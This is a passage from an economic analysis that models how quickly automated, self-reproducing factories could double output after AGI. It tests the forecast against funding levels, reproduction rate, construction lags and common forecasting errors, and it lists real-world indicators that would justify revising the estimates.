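
### Changing one input at a time

The table gives the start date and then the doubling date for each case, in years after AGI. Each row changes only one input.

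| Change | Spare cash | Private boom | Mobilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 and 12.5 | 1.7 and 8.7 | 0.2 and 4.5 |
| g is 0.45 | 5.9 and 16.0 | 1.9 and 10.9 | 0.2 and 5.4 |
| g is 0.3 | 7.7 and 22.7 | 2.1 and 15.0 | 0.2 and 6.9 |
| Half the money goes to computing | 6.0 and 13.6 | 2.5 and 9.8 | 0.4 and 5.6 |
| Construction lag of six months | 5.4 and 13.0 | 2.2 and 9.2 | 0.7 and 5.0 |
| Construction lag of one year | 6.3 and 14.7 | 2.8 and 10.4 | 1.2 and 5.8 |
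| Construction lag of two years | 8.0 and 18.3 | 3.9 and 13.1 | 2.2 and 7.5 |

Binder's figure for g is 0.45 if machines run only as many hours as they do now, and g is roughly 0.3 if the owners consume nearly half of the output. Scarce oil could also lower g later. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that building enough capital for an economy four times the present size would use up most of the world's oil reserves. A forecaster could therefore reasonably use 0.6 up to the first doubling and a lower rate after it.

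Some readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that advanced chips might limit g instead, because chip factories are complex and take a long time to equip. Binder replied that chips make up too little of the economy's capital to hold back the rest, but he had not studied this in detail and accepted that one of his broad industry categories could hide a shortage. If the readers are right, g would be lower for the first few years, and extra money would do little to raise it.

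The lag rows add the wait for the first factories to both dates. Longer lags also lower g. *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that g falls from 0.66 to 0.59 when the lag for buildings rises from six months to one year, and to 0.48 when it rises to two years. Those rates don't account for more expensive mining and energy, so the one-year and two-year rows instead use 0.6 reduced in the same proportions, which gives 0.54 and 0.44. The six-month row keeps 0.6, which already allows for a six-month lag in later generations.

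Spending half the money on computing delays the doubling date by about 1.1 years in every case. If the mobilisation's own orders doubled machinery prices, that would delay its doubling date by about as much.

The best single set of dates probably comes from the one-year row, with the share in the mobilisation case halved to allow for those higher prices. The start dates are then 6.3, 2.8 and 1.4 years after AGI, and the doubling dates are 14.7, 10.4 and 7.0 years after AGI. The 7.0-year figure is close to the 5.8 to 6.7 years in Binder's sector model with a one-year lag and savings of 50% or 30%. It is probably a little late, because suppliers would expand and prices would fall again. With a one-year lag, the new factories add nothing to output in the first year, whoever pays for them.

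### When funding rises each year

Funding is unlikely to stay flat. Suppose investors start at 0.1% of GDP a year and multiply their spending by 2.5 every year until it reaches 13% of GDP. They would be spending $33 billion a year at the start, $83 billion after one year, $206 billion after two and $516 billion after three.

The calculation has two parts, one for the rise in funding and one for the years after the cap. The growth rate of funding, b, is the natural logarithm of 2.5, or about 0.916.

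1. Funding reaches the cap when it has multiplied by 130. That takes ln(130)/0.916, or 5.31 years.
2. While funding rises, the sector's capital as a share of GDP is 0.001 × (e^(bt) − e^(gt))/(b − g). After 5.31 years this is 0.001 × (130 − 24.2)/0.316, which equals 0.334, or about $11 trillion.
3. After that, investors put in a steady 13%. The time until capital reaches three times GDP is (1/g) × ln[(κ + θ/g)/(0.334 + θ/g)]. With θ/g at 0.217, this is (1/0.6) × ln(3.217/0.551), or 2.94 years.
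4. The two periods add up to 8.25 years.

The doubling date is therefore about 8.3 years after AGI, compared with 12.5 if funding stayed at 0.1%. The start date is 3.0 years after AGI instead of 4.9.

Most of the improvement comes from the early increases. If funding stopped rising at 1% of GDP, the start date would still be 3.0 years and the doubling date would be 10.0 years. Raising the cap from 1% to 13% brings the doubling date forward by only another 1.7 years, but increases total spending from about $2.8 trillion to $17 trillion. A steady 1% from the first day would do nearly as well as the gradual rise to 13%, reaching the doubling date only five months later for a sixth of the money. A dollar invested on the first day grows into $24 of capital by the time funding reaches the cap, so making up for a slow start takes much more money later.

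Multiplying funding for robot factories by 2.5 every year is also faster than anything in the AI boom so far. The five technology companies' investment rose by at most 98% in a year. If funding doubled every year instead, the start date would be 3.4 years after AGI and the doubling date 9.2 years after.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table starts from the private boom and varies each input over a wide but defensible range to rank the inputs. The highest g, 0.95, is Binder's rate for machines that never stop. The last column shows how long total output takes to double a second time, a measure of growth after the transition.

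| Input | Range | Start date | First doubling date | Years from first doubling to second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment share | 13% to 0.1% | 0.2 to 4.9 | 4.5 to 12.5 | 1.8 in both cases |
| Self-reproduction rate | 0.95 to 0.3 | 1.4 to 2.1 | 6.0 to 15.0 | 1.2 to 3.6 |
| Construction lag | None to two years | 1.7 to 3.9 | 8.7 to 13.1 | 1.8 to 2.5 |
| Share diverted to computing | None to half | 1.7 to 2.5 | 8.7 to 9.8 | 1.8 in both cases |

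Funding affects the start date most, followed by construction lag, the split with computing and g. Funding moves the start date by 4.7 years, and g moves it by less than nine months. The doubling date depends most on g, which moves it by nine years, followed by funding at eight, the lag at more than four and the split at about one. Funding has little effect on the time between the first and second doublings. Increasing it 130-fold shortens that gap by about a month, while tripling g shortens it by two thirds.

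Funding and g have similar effects on the doubling date only because the funding range is so wide. Almost nobody expects private investors to provide 13% of GDP. If funding ranged only from 0.3% to 5% of GDP, the low and high cases for private money, it would move the doubling date by 4.6 years, about half as much as g does. Funding would still have the largest effect on the start date, moving it by 2.7 years, but this is only slightly more than the effect of the construction lag.

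### Common errors

Forecasters can usually detect double counting by checking whether their funding sources add up to more than machine makers and builders receive. In the boom case, counting the whole $330 billion twice would move the start date eight months earlier and the doubling date more than a year earlier. These errors are modest because the formula is not very sensitive to funding, but they always make the forecast too early.

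Counting announcements as spending makes the budget jump in the year of a press release, without any matching purchases. Counting the full value of a long contract at once causes the same error. Anthropic's total computing commitments equal 2.7% of one year's US GDP, but the payments due within twelve months equal only 0.2%.

A forecast can also mistakenly divide worldwide spending by one country's GDP. Epoch AI's $25 trillion was 24% of world output, which implies a world GDP of about $104 trillion. A worldwide investment of $1 trillion a year is about 1% of world GDP but 3% of American GDP, and those shares give doubling dates of 8.7 and 6.9 years. The warning sign of this mistake is a share too large to fit within the investment recorded in the country's national accounts.

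Imports make this harder to spot because they add machines without adding to GDP. *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎* (牛, 2026) reports that imports of all kinds took about 2.6 percentage points off US growth in the third quarter of 2026. Imported machines belong in the country's investment share, but not in an estimate of what its own factories can produce.

A forecast that ignores inflation can produce a doubling date even without any robots. In the second quarter of 2026, US GDP in current dollars rose at an annual rate of 8.0%, while output rose at only 1.5%, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026). If both rates continued, GDP in current dollars would double in nine years, but output would be only 14% higher. Inflation also reduces what a fixed budget can buy. The prices of everything Americans bought rose at an annual rate of 5.8% that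 quarter, and after three years at that rate, $330 billion would buy about 16% less. A forecast that doesn't specify which year's dollars it uses probably ignores inflation.

The last common error is to combine explosive growth with today's interest rates, for example by assuming that output grows by 30% a year while power companies still borrow at 5%. Even if rates eventually fall, borrowing may not be cheap while the factories are being built. In Caballero's model, the interest rate rises during the transition, when investment accelerates, but ends up lower than it started.

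### Figures that should change the forecast

The most useful figure is what companies and governments have actually paid for automated factories, the robots that work in them and the power stations that supply them. On a logarithmic scale, the boundary between the spare-cash case and the boom is about $100 billion a year, and between the boom and the mobilisation about $1.2 trillion. If this spending more than doubles two years running, the rising-funding calculation is a better guide than any of the flat cases.

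Total business investment is a poor substitute. It grew at an annual rate of 12.7% in the third quarter of 2026 in the first estimate (Rainey) and 16.1% in the second (牛). Equipment investment grew by 21.8%, but much of that was servers and other AI hardware, while factory construction was falling.

| Figure | Late 2026 | When to revise |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on automated factories | No reliable total, but well below $100 billion a year | Change case if it passes $100 billion or $1.2 trillion a year |
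| Factory construction, after removing price rises | Falling | Raise the investment share if it rises together with orders for industrial machinery |
| Machinery prices compared with other prices | No clear sign of robot demand | Reduce the investment share if prices rise while deliveries stay flat |
| Time to build a factory | Under a year in China, often two years or more in the West | Use the matching lag row |
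| Net new capital per dollar of automated capital | No complete example exists | Use it as g, if it covers the whole supply chain |
| 10-year real yield | 2.91% | A rise of two points with no new deficit or inflation worries suggests that investors expect faster growth |

The fifth figure will be the most useful once it exists, but only if the plants it covers include their own mines, steel mills and power stations. A robot factory alone might produce several times its own value in robots each year, but we could infer very little from that about how fast the whole supply chain could grow.

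Electricity generation is the best check on later growth. Binder expects it to double in about four years, which requires average growth of 19% a year. Growth would be slower than that in the early years, but if it were still only a few per cent a year three years after AGI, it would be too late to meet his date. GDP is the least useful check, because in the boom case, with a one-year construction lag, robot factories would add only about 0.4% to output by the end of the second year.
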